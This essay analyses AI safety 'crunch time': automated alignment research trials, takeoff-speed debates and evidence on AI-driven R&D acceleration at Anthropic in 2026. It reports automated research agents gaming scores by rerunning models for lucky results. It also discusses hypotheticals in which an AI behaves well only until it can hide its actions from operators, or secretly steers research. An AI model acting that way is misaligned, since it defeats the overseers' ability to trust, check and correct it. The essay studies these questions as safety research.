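Suppose 1,000 people do safety research for ten years, a total of 10,000 researcher-years. The leading company then has AI labour equal to 100,000 researchers, and superintelligence arrives one year later. These inputs are invented, although the size of the AI workforce comes from an illustration Ajeya Cotra gave 80,000 Hours, in which a company has 100,000 human-equivalent AIs and puts perhaps 100 of them on safety. The table shows how much safety work the AIs would add in the final year at that share and at larger ones, excluding human work that year.

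| AIs working on safety | Researcher-years they add | Their part of all safety work |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (0.1%) | 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 (1%) | 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 (10%) | 10,000 | 50% |
| 50,000 (50%) | 50,000 | 83% |

At Cotra's figure, the AIs would do a tenth as much safety work each year as humans were already doing. The shortest period containing most of the work would then be just over five years of ordinary human research, which people wouldn't call crunch time. At a 50% share, five times as much work would be done in a single year as in the decade before it.

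A shorter final period would need a larger share of AI labor to go to safety. If humans have done H researcher-years of safety work and N AIs are available for T years, most of the work happens in that period only if the share is greater than H / (N × T). With the invented numbers, that is 10% for one year, 20% for six months and 40% for three months. If the period were shorter than about five weeks, even the entire AI workforce could not match the decade of human work.

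So this kind of crunch time will happen only if companies choose to put most of their human-level AIs on alignment, and no company has committed to that. Their present behaviour is one guide to what they would choose. They already employ many human researchers and put only a small minority of them on alignment. If it will make sense to put most human-level AIs on alignment, it is fair to ask why it doesn't make sense to put most human researchers on it now. A company could answer that today's systems are far from dangerous and that human-level AI will be much closer to being so. But it would still have close rivals, and so the same reason to keep racing.

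A small share might be enough, though. If a company keeps 5% of its labour on safety throughout, automation multiplies its safety work by the same factor as its capability work. Safety work might even grow faster than capability work if a shortage of computing power holds back capability research more. In the example, 5% would yield 5,000 researcher-years, a third of all the safety work ever done. That would not count as crunch time by output, but it could be enough if the difficulty of making AI safe does not rise much faster than the difficulty of making it powerful.

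### What automated researchers did in 2026

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) provides some direct evidence of how far AI can multiply safety labour. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model trains a stronger one, standing in for humans who must one day supervise AI smarter than themselves. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than its teacher and 1 if it performs as well as it can. Two human researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and reached 0.23. After five more days and 800 hours of combined work, the AIs reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that automating this kind of research is already practical.

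However, the best method scored only 0.47 when the researchers moved it from chat to coding tasks. It also brought no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. They tested only one idea on that system, so the result is weak evidence about what a longer attempt would achieve.

A larger trial followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten known faults in AI models, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of the literature, wrote up a proposed training method before testing it, then trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the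 trained model on three to five public benchmarks, and the agents read one another's results on a shared forum before trying again.

To guard against false success, the researchers hid one further benchmark from the agents, rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, and had another AI check the code for forbidden shortcuts. They scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score it closed. Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. The top method for each fault also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger.

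For comparison, 28 human safety researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together they covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with an average of 20% for the humans' proposals. The best human proposal did far better than that average, since Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of it. Chen and colleagues also warn that the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and that the agents' score owes something to luck because it was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

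The humans were paid $150 an hour, while the agents cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips used for training. In April, when Anthropic included those chips, the figure was $22 an hour. Even at that price, the budget for one human researcher would pay for about seven agents.

The last experiment in the August trial is closest to what AI companies hope to do at crunch time. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve a somewhat more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 sets of training data, and the best closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. These figures cover only the ten faults Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

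### Whether the labour adds up

The arithmetic above treats 50,000 AIs working for one year as equal to 1,000 people working for fifty years. That is right only if researchers can divide the work freely, and much safety research seems hard to divide.

Some discoveries have to come in order. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that if a solution takes several leaps, and each is hard to think of until the previous one has been made, 100 AIs can search for the next leap together but must still make the leaps one at a time. *A note about differential technological development* illustrates this with a toy model in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in pieces that each take one person five years, and many people can work on different pieces at once. The other 100 come in four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. To finish the long pieces in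 one year, AIs would have to work 25 times as fast as people, and adding more AIs of the same speed would not help.

According to the post, the long pieces will probably be in theory, where researchers need the right concepts before they can make progress, and the short ones in work such as observing how existing systems behave. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, is more hopeful about theory. In a podcast interview with Reed (2026), he argued that it may be unusually easy to automate because AI can propose conjectures, search for counterexamples and verify proofs. Both views could be right, since AI might settle a well-posed conjecture overnight but take a long time to find the concept that makes it worth posing.

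Researchers can also duplicate one another's work. When Anthropic ran the April trial without giving each agent a different starting point, they all quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. In August, 98% of the methods for sycophancy relied on the same published technique. A shared forum seems to help. Agents with one closed 23.3% of the gap on sycophancy, compared with 17.1% for agents without one, but Chen and colleagues ran each version only once. These trials used teams of five and nine agents, and nobody knows how much work 10,000 agents would duplicate.

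Experiments also take time. Half-hour training runs let the August agents try many ideas, but some faults may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days. If each test took five days, only 73 could be run one after another in a year, whereas 73 half-hour runs would take a day and a half. Chen and colleagues are concerned that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability. Delays would be worse outside the laboratory, where factories must make protective equipment and governments must meet to negotiate.

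The most serious limit may be checking the work. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry most about tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is reliably wrong. The last step of safety research is such a task, because it means combining many imperfect experiments into a single estimate of how likely a new AI is to be safe. The April and August trials avoided this problem by using tasks that a program could score.

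Suppose 1,000 AI agents each produce a study suggesting that a new model is honest. If the studies are independent, together they are very strong evidence. If the agents are copies of one model and share a mistaken assumption about what dishonesty looks like, the 1,000 studies may provide little more evidence than one. Training rewards AI for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones people miss. Bowkis and colleagues point out that scientists usually recover from such mistakes by trying again. But with a dangerous AI, the first sign of a mistake might be the damage the AI does after its release.

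Some misconduct is easier to catch. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods their agents proposed. In most of these, an agent had rerun the same model to try to get a better score by chance. The researchers caught the cheating partly by reading the agents' reasoning, and they note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The invented example can also include the time it takes to check AI work. If a person needs a month to check one researcher-year of AI work, the 1,000 human researchers could check 12,000 researcher-years in the final year if they did nothing else. That would cover everything the AIs produced at a 10% share. At a 50% share, about three quarters of the AIs' work would go unchecked, and people would have to leave it unused, trust it, or rely on other AIs to check it.

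Counting researcher-years therefore overstates what a large AI workforce could add, though it is a reasonable measure for problems with a reliable score. For concepts and overall judgements, a longer window would probably help more than a larger workforce, so crunch time, defined by output, might arrive only for safety research that can be scored reliably.

### When safety needs the largest share

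The period with the most safety work may not be the one in which it is most needed. The safety tax is the share of effort that developers must devote to safety in order to stay safe, and it probably changes as AI becomes more capable. One argument is that it peaks at mild-to-moderate superintelligence.

According to the argument, the tax is fairly low while AI is about as capable as people. Such systems would struggle to build their own base of power. They would also struggle to set up a rival AI laboratory, which takes a huge amount of computing power and an organisation too large to hide. They might try to steer research secretly from inside an AI company, but the company could watch for this and would have far more power.

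The tax would fall again for strong superintelligence. By then, researchers (many of them AIs) would have worked out much of the theory and had plenty of practice with dangerous systems, so they might know how to build minds that think safely by design and need little supervision.

In between, AI would be able to do enormous damage while the methods for making it safe were still immature. Progress would also be at its most uneven. AI might be superhuman at capability research, where a score shows which ideas work, but much weaker at safety research, where judging an idea may take something like philosophical skill. Before superintelligence, the automation of different fields advances at a human pace, so no field can get very far ahead. Strong superintelligence could probably automate any field its developers chose.

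If this is right, the most critical period begins some time after the automation of AI research, which Cotra treats as the start of crunch time. It might even begin after the output window, which ends when superintelligence arrives. Putting a fixed share of AI labour on safety would then be a poor policy. If a company needs to put 5% of its AI labour on safety at first and 40% in the later, more dangerous stage, a constant 20% would be four times what it needs early on and half what it needs later. Companies would do better to agree on a rising share in advance, while there is time to negotiate.

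The argument holds only if AI of roughly human ability cannot do irreparable harm on its own and the lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. Irving doubts that the lessons will carry over reliably. He told Reed that he expects a "phase shift" when AI passes human level, and that all the evidence so far comes from systems below that level. He recalled a Google DeepMind chatbot that researchers had trained to answer factual questions without racism. When they also taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. If safe behaviour similarly fails to transfer at each new level of ability, the tax may not fall when expected.

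Strong superintelligence may also not be good at the philosophical side of safety research. AI has tended to do better at subjects with clear right answers, and one critic of the argument gave superintelligence only a 30 or 40% chance of being philosophically competent without a special effort by its developers. Nobody has measured the safety tax at any level of ability, so where it peaks is a guess. The case that the tax is low at strong superintelligence is weaker than the case that it rises beforehand, because the low-tax case assumes that people get through the dangerous stage and learn from it.

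### Whether work done now still counts

With half of the AI workforce on safety, the AIs in the invented example would match one person's ten-year career in under two hours, and a decade of work by all the human researchers in about ten weeks. People who take such numbers seriously have reason to wonder whether safety research is worth doing today. They might instead work on getting later AI systems to do useful work safely, or campaign for a pause. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* notes that many campaigners for a pause also seem to assume this speedup, since a pause of limited length makes most sense if research will go faster later.

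The main reply is that early work determines which questions the AI labour is spent on. The August trial supports this. People had written the benchmarks that defined what the agents should fix, and nearly all the sycophancy methods used a technique that built on work published in 2023. In a single test, agents closed 20.7% of the gap without access to the survey of earlier research and 29.4% with it. Chen and colleagues warn that automated researchers have nothing to aim at when a fault is new or rare and has no benchmark.

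On the other hand, Chen and colleagues found that agents did about as well in 30 runs where they chose their own direction as in 30 that began from a human expert's idea. Both groups had the same literature and benchmarks. This suggests that proposing another fix for a well-studied fault is of little use now, and that finding a new fault and a way to measure it is much more useful. However, the evidence covers only research that a program can score. Where people have to judge the results, the understanding they build beforehand could matter a great deal.

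Early work also has to reach whoever directs the AI labour. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that slow research keeps its value because AI researchers may take it up later. One reply argues that the heads of AI companies will have little say in what those researchers work on, because the best models do not stay private for long. Outsiders could then choose the questions themselves. In the example, buying 1% of the AI labour would get them 1,000 researcher-years, as much safety research as all the humans were doing in a year.

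## Whether a distinct period exists if progress is continuous

All three definitions of crunch time assume that some period stands out from the years around it. Someone who expects AI to improve smoothly can doubt this:

- AI's abilities grow without jumps.
- The importance of what people do at any given time rises smoothly with those abilities.
- So no period stands out.

Even if AI progress is continuous, it does not follow that there is no distinct crunch time. A hill rises without jumps, but it is still distinct from the plain around it. A skeptic would also have to show that progress will be slow.

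### Continuous, gradual and predictable

Writers on takeoff often treat three properties of progress as one. Progress is continuous if AI capabilities pass through every intermediate level, gradual if they change little in the time people need to respond, and predictable if people could have forecast them from the earlier trend.

Progress can have one of these properties without the others. If a city's Covid cases double every three days, 100 cases become about 100,000 in a month. That growth is continuous and fairly predictable, but it isn't gradual. If a minimum wage goes up slightly every April, its growth is gradual but not continuous.

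How gradual AI progress is determines whether any period stands out as crunch time. How predictable progress is determines whether people can see that period coming, and how continuous it is determines whether there is a stage when AI is useful and people can still control it.

### Christiano's smooth but fast takeoff

The view that takeoff can be continuous and still fast by ordinary standards comes largely from *Takeoff speeds* (2018), a blog post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in one year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times today's rate. Christiano called this a slow takeoff, a name that has confused people. The textbook published by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, notes that it is "by no means" slow. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for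 “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* adds that a smooth takeoff could even be faster in calendar time than an abrupt one.

Christiano reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the better version. So before anyone has AI that can double the economy in a year, someone will have AI that can make it grow by 50% a year, and they will have a strong incentive to use it. He thought the gap between the two would probably be years.

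In a long online exchange with Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed that progress will be continuous (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). His main counterexample is that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans but nothing like 10% of the impact. Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies will try to make AI useful at every stage. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still shows that a small change in design can bring many abilities at once. Heavy investment makes such a jump less likely, since more teams will already have tried the easy improvements, but it can't rule one out.

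Even without a surprise, the continuous progress Christiano described could happen quickly. He described a point at which AI makes the whole field of AI research twice as fast. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, all the later doublings together would take twelve months (6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on), with no sudden jump along the way.

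Tom Davidson reached a similar conclusion in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has just trained one can run many copies. He estimated that OpenAI could have run GPT-4 on about 300,000 tasks at once. If a model two generations later matched the company's average researcher, its research workforce could grow from hundreds to tens of millions. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to overthrow humanity would follow in less than a year, with no break in the trend. His workforce estimate assumes that all the chips used for training go to running copies. The usable workforce would be smaller because experiments also need chips.

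He was less certain in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, where he assumed no jumps in progress and measured takeoff as the time AI takes to go from being able to do 20% of economic tasks to being able to do 100%. He gave about a 15% chance that this would take less than a year and about a 60% chance that it would take less than five.

### How steady progress can have a concentrated effect

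Steady growth in automation can produce most of its speedup in a short period, even without a feedback loop. Suppose a research project consists of tasks done one after another, and people take 100 days to finish them. If AI does a share f of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, the project takes 100 × (1 − f) days, so it goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Computer engineers call this relationship Amdahl's law. The table shows what happens if f rises by ten percentage points every year.

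| Year | Share done by AI | Days the project takes | Times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50 | 2 |
| 1 | 60% | 40 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 70% | 30 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 80% | 20 | 5 |
| 4 | 90% | 10 | 10 |
| 4.9 | 99% | 1 | 100 |

Going from 2 to 10 times as fast takes four years, and going from 10 to 100 times takes less than a year. About five weeks later, AI does everything and the formula no longer gives any limit on the speed.

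The number of days saved rises by the same amount every year, but a graph of projects finished per year would bend upwards until it was almost vertical. Both describe the same history, so people have to say what they are measuring before they can argue about whether progress is smooth. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Someone publishes a minor paper in the year it goes from 5 to 15, but everything in society changes in the year it goes from 66 to 200.

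The same thing can happen to a whole economy. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that AI's contribution could grow steadily for years before it shows up in output figures. Suppose AI can replace any worker, human output stays at 100, and AI output triples every year, from about 4 to 11, 33, 100 and 300. Total output then rises from 104 to 111, 133, 200 and 400, so it grows by 7%, 20%, 50% and 100%. The first year's growth might look like an ordinary boom.

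This economy is almost exactly on Christiano's boundary, because output roughly doubles in the four years before it doubles in a single year. In a reply to the post that is evidently his, Christiano put the probability of a fast takeoff on his own test at between 40% and 50%, up from 30%. Nearly all of that probability was for cases close to the boundary, and he put less than 10% on a sudden leap.

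### What weakens the example

AI would take time to do its share of the work. If it worked 20 times as fast as people, the project would go 1.9 times as fast with AI doing 50% of the work, 6.9 times as fast at 90% and 17 times as fast at 99%. It could never go more than 20 times as fast.

The last tasks may also be the hardest to automate. If the share of tasks left to people halved every two years, the project's speed would double every two years. Going from 10 to 100 times as fast would then take more than six and a half years.

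People can also partly substitute one kind of work for another. A team that is short of human judgement might run many more AI experiments and accept somewhat worse results. Christiano expected that by the time AI removed people from a process altogether, they would have been improving its output only modestly, so removing them would not suddenly speed it up. Yudkowsky replied that this poorly describes how cars replaced horses or how Go programs overtook humans. In his reply on the economic example, Christiano also stressed that people and AI produce more together than separately. He thought there was perhaps a 30% chance that their different strengths on short and long tasks would be enough to make takeoff clearly slow.

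Finally, the list of tasks can change. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that people will move to tasks AI can't yet do, including some that don't exist today. If researchers kept adding steps so that people still did a fifth of every project, projects would stay five times as fast no matter how many of the old steps AI took over.

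The hundredfold burst is therefore an extreme case. Real research probably has some steps that people can skip and others that they can't, and how steep the curve becomes depends on the mix.

### Whether importance follows ability

The doubter also assumes that the importance of human choices rises smoothly with AI's abilities. Yudkowsky's comparison of AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction shows why it might not. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, the reaction dies away. Raising that number by 0.2%, to 1.001, makes the reaction grow about 22,000-fold in 10,000 rounds. Yudkowsky thinks self-improving AI could cross a similar threshold, so that AI mediocre at self-improvement might come only a month before AI that was great at it.

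His other example is an AI that wants something its operators would forbid. If it could hide only 95% of what it was doing, it would behave well to avoid being caught, but it might pursue its goal if it were certain of hiding everything. A small gain in ability would then reverse its behaviour, and the operators' last chance to examine it would matter far more than their earlier ones.

Human choices can create thresholds too. Christiano thought a sudden takeoff was very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day became willing. Even if AI's abilities had grown steadily in the meantime, the effect on research would arrive all at once.

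Delays in adoption can have a similar effect. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a slide deck on Davidson's model, distinguishes how fast AI improves from how fast its impact grows. Suppose new systems appear in years 0, 3 and 6, and businesses take ten years to adopt the first, seven to adopt the second and four to adopt the third, because better AI needs less help to integrate. All three would take effect in year 10.

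People who hope for a smooth takeoff can still single out a period. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, even if takeoff is slow and continuous. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at most tasks.)

### The case that there is no critical period

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI methods could improve suddenly, but they expect the effects to take decades, because companies must build products, people must change how they work, and institutions must adapt their rules. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until they redesigned their factories around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

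*AGI is not a milestone* also rejects the idea of a critical point after which people could no longer stay in control. It distinguishes an AI's capability, which belongs to the system, from its power, which depends on what people let it do. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, extends the case to AI that improves itself. It argues that many of the limits on AI lie outside the system, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. If these arguments are right, important decisions will be spread over decades, though there might be smaller peaks as different sectors feel the effects at different times.

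A large survey of AI experts offers some support. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the policy research organisation RAND, reports the survey's median forecasts as 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Question wording can shift such forecasts by ten to fifteen years, which would not easily explain the 69-year gap.

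Decades of delay are much less plausible inside an AI company, which can use a new model in its own research without winning customers or waiting for a regulator. AI already writes most of Anthropic's approved code. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that code is only part of research, and they list other obstacles, including the cost of computing power and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas. But they concede that AI might come to improve itself without limit, that this could have some sudden effects, and that the world needs early warning of it. They also point out that AGI could arrive long before or long after AI becomes able to improve itself. That is a reason to date the start of crunch time from the automation of AI research, as Ajeya Cotra does, rather than from a company's announcement that it has built AGI.

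Yudkowsky agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that rules and bureaucracy will block AI from much of the economy. He expects growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI strong enough to get round these obstacles kills everyone, while Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep the obstacles in place. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan argued that one obstacle is that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations, which limits its speed. Cotra asked what would happen if AI could instead transfer what it learned in areas where data is easy to collect. If it could, the limit might loosen in many industries at about the same time.

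Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the wider disagreement comes from looking at two different historical records. People who expect slow change point to the steady growth of the last century or more, when electricity, television and computers brought no visible acceleration. Those who expect fast change look back 10,000 years and see growth speeding up. The first group sees the second's forecast as one more prediction of a revolution that won't arrive, while the second sees the first as invoking bottlenecks without checking how much they would slow things down. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may be so but has no bearing on whether they are right.

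Recent experience can't easily settle the matter. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), writers from both camps agreed that AI will behave mostly like a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, if it does, so both would expect a few uneventful years beforehand.

### How much discontinuity the definitions need

Rose Hadshar defines crunch time as a period in which important decisions are much more concentrated than before or after, which doesn't require a jump in AI's abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast counts against such a period because they expect the decisions to be spread out, whether or not AI's abilities jump.

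The definition based on safety work doesn't require a jump in progress either. If the amount of safety work done each year doubles annually until superintelligence arrives, just over half of all the work falls in the last year. If it grows by 10% a year, about half falls in the last seven years, which is roughly how long the annual amount takes to double. The growth rate determines the length of the window, and the arrival of superintelligence determines when it ends. Without that endpoint, every year would look like crunch time, because the latest doubling period would always contain about half the work done so far.

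Cotra's definition of crunch time requires a limited interval between the automation of AI research and the loss of control, and a large enough jump in AI capabilities would leave no interval. She advises against waiting for crunch time to use AI for protective work, which implies that the period isn't wholly distinct from the time before it. She also expects weaker systems to change the world considerably before AI beats every expert at remote work.

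Her interval can be real even if its start is blurred. Childhood gradually becomes adulthood, but the law picks a birthday because people need a date to act on. Sarma and colleagues suggest a similar line for AI. They advise governments to rethink plans based on long timelines if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. In the 100-day example, research is twice as fast at that point, and governments would have four years before it became ten times as fast.

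## Whether the period had begun by late 2026

Anthropic may have been improving its models at about twice its earlier pace by October 2026. In August, though, AI led only about a quarter of the company's research and did none of it without people. People who accept these figures can still disagree about whether crunch time has begun, because each definition requires different evidence. It had probably not begun by the end of November 2026 on Ajeya Cotra's definition, but it may have begun for lawmakers on Rose Hadshar's. Nobody can know yet whether it has begun on the definition based on safety work.

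### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic's 26% figure comes from an index it published in September. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic sampled its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and listed about 15,000 tasks in model development. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated the task was.

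The ratings run from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely on its own. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. In August, 26% of the work was at AL4 and none was at AL5. More than 90% was at or above the level where people and AI collaborate.

Claude was both the subject and the judge, so any tendency to overrate AI's part in the work would raise the score. The list of tasks may also be a problem. If cheap AI labour led staff to run many more routine experiments, AI's share of the work could rise without AI taking over anything people used to do. Neither problem could easily explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, but both make it hard to say how far 26% is from full automation.

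Cotra's preferred measure is the share of code changes that AI both mostly writes and mostly reviews. Anthropic's figure of over 80% covers only the writing. Its monitoring data show that people at the company look at very little of what its agents do, although monitoring is not the same as code review. In August, an automated system examined more than a billion decisions by AI agents before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reads transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week, of which the 50 or so most urgent go to a person.

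OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct it. OpenAI reports that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully needed human help. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

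Ryan Greenblatt's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, 2026) explains why AI still needs a lot of help despite how much it can do. Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing guidance for AI agents and set them to work on two large software projects. He judged that they did between three and twelve months of useful work. On a difficult AI research task, the same setup made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, because the agents were poor at finding good ideas and choosing between them.

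On a software project, AI can write its own tests and keep correcting its mistakes until the program passes. Much AI research can't be checked so easily, because someone has to run an expensive experiment or judge whether an idea is promising. Greenblatt thought that AI with the research taste of the top human experts was at least several years away at the current rate of improvement. In the same post, he put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from about 15%. He thought very fast AI engineers with mediocre taste could greatly speed up research, so a company's progress could accelerate long before it had automated its researchers.

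### How much faster progress has become

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked inside the company for eleven weeks, saw results for unreleased models and interviewed about fifteen people. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

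The main evidence that METR could publish is an index combining many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have risen on it 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

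METR lists reasons why its estimate could be too high or too low. The index favours tasks whose results are easy to check, which are the ones Greenblatt found AI best at. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen further in recent months.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, 80% of the increase is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is roughly compatible with the finding Anthropic gave in September in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, that AI had not yet caused a sustained doubling of its pace. (A system card is a document about a model's tests and risks.)

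Staff give much higher estimates. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, people using Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and a faster individual does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had made similar criticisms of the report's staff survey and objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

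Controlled trials would be better evidence, but they are getting harder to run. METR (2026) recruited 47 new developers and 10 from its first randomised trial for a second version, and found that the spread of AI tools had made the effect on individual tasks harder to measure. A trial needs people who will do some of their normal work without AI, and those people become less typical as others come to depend on it.

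Even a reliable doubling of the pace would fall well short of an intelligence explosion unless the pace kept rising. Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, concluded that the feedback loop was not yet self-sustaining. Chan and colleagues agreed that productivity gains had not reached the necessary threshold by September, but thought newer systems were probably approaching it. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress within twelve months, but it was not confident, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

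The technologist Ramez Naam was more sceptical, and in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) he read the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. METR's later findings weaken the general case for scepticism, since they include models the public had not seen. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could show steady progress with a single jump at Mythos, but he thinks this account fails once the internal models are included. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.) But METR studied only Anthropic, so its findings do not refute Naam's point about OpenAI.

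### How a company could pass the start unseen

Chan and colleagues suggest detecting the onset of an intelligence explosion by tracking how much of the research AI does and how fast AI improves. Examples of these measures are AI's share of research contributions and how quickly companies reduce the computing power needed for a given result. A company might still notice the change late, because its measures of speed describe past progress.

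If AI took over a company's research on 1 January and the pace jumped, the first model built entirely at the new pace might finish training in April and reach the public in July. Analysts would want to see two or three more models before they called it a trend. If that took until December, a six-month crunch time would have ended before anyone outside the company noticed it.

Benchmarks can also become too easy to measure further progress, as Cotra pointed out. The LessWrong user wunan posted a discussion of an Anthropic system card that described all the company's tests of AI research skill as close to saturation. Until a company has harder tests, it has to rely more on what its staff think of the model.

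Public data can also mislead because releasing models more often can look like faster progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, tests for acceleration by fitting eight growth curves to four versions of the data, one of which corrects for this. Revenue is another possible sign of acceleration, since customers pay for models that do useful work. Todd (2026) found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

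Combined revenue growth could accelerate without any company growing faster. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If two hypothetical companies had revenues of 90 and 10, and the first tripled every year while the second grew tenfold, their total would go from 100 to 370 and then to 1,810. The total would grow 3.7-fold in the first year and 4.9-fold in the second, although neither company's growth rate had changed.

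*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared three versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that such a delay had already occurred.

The third version, on 10 November, contained a more important change. Anthropic said that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-driven acceleration, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. METR calls this threshold an early warning. A company reaches it when it makes, or expects to make, as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the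 increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

Taking expectations into account makes sense if the evidence always arrives late, but it makes the decision harder to check. Anthropic has not said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when, and METR could not publish the forecasts it saw. The terms of the assessment let Anthropic remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

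Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the danger METR is worried about. This is a dilemma for Cotra's proposal that companies report their progress regularly. Rivals would gain little from a single number for the pace but could gain a lot from an explanation of what causes it.

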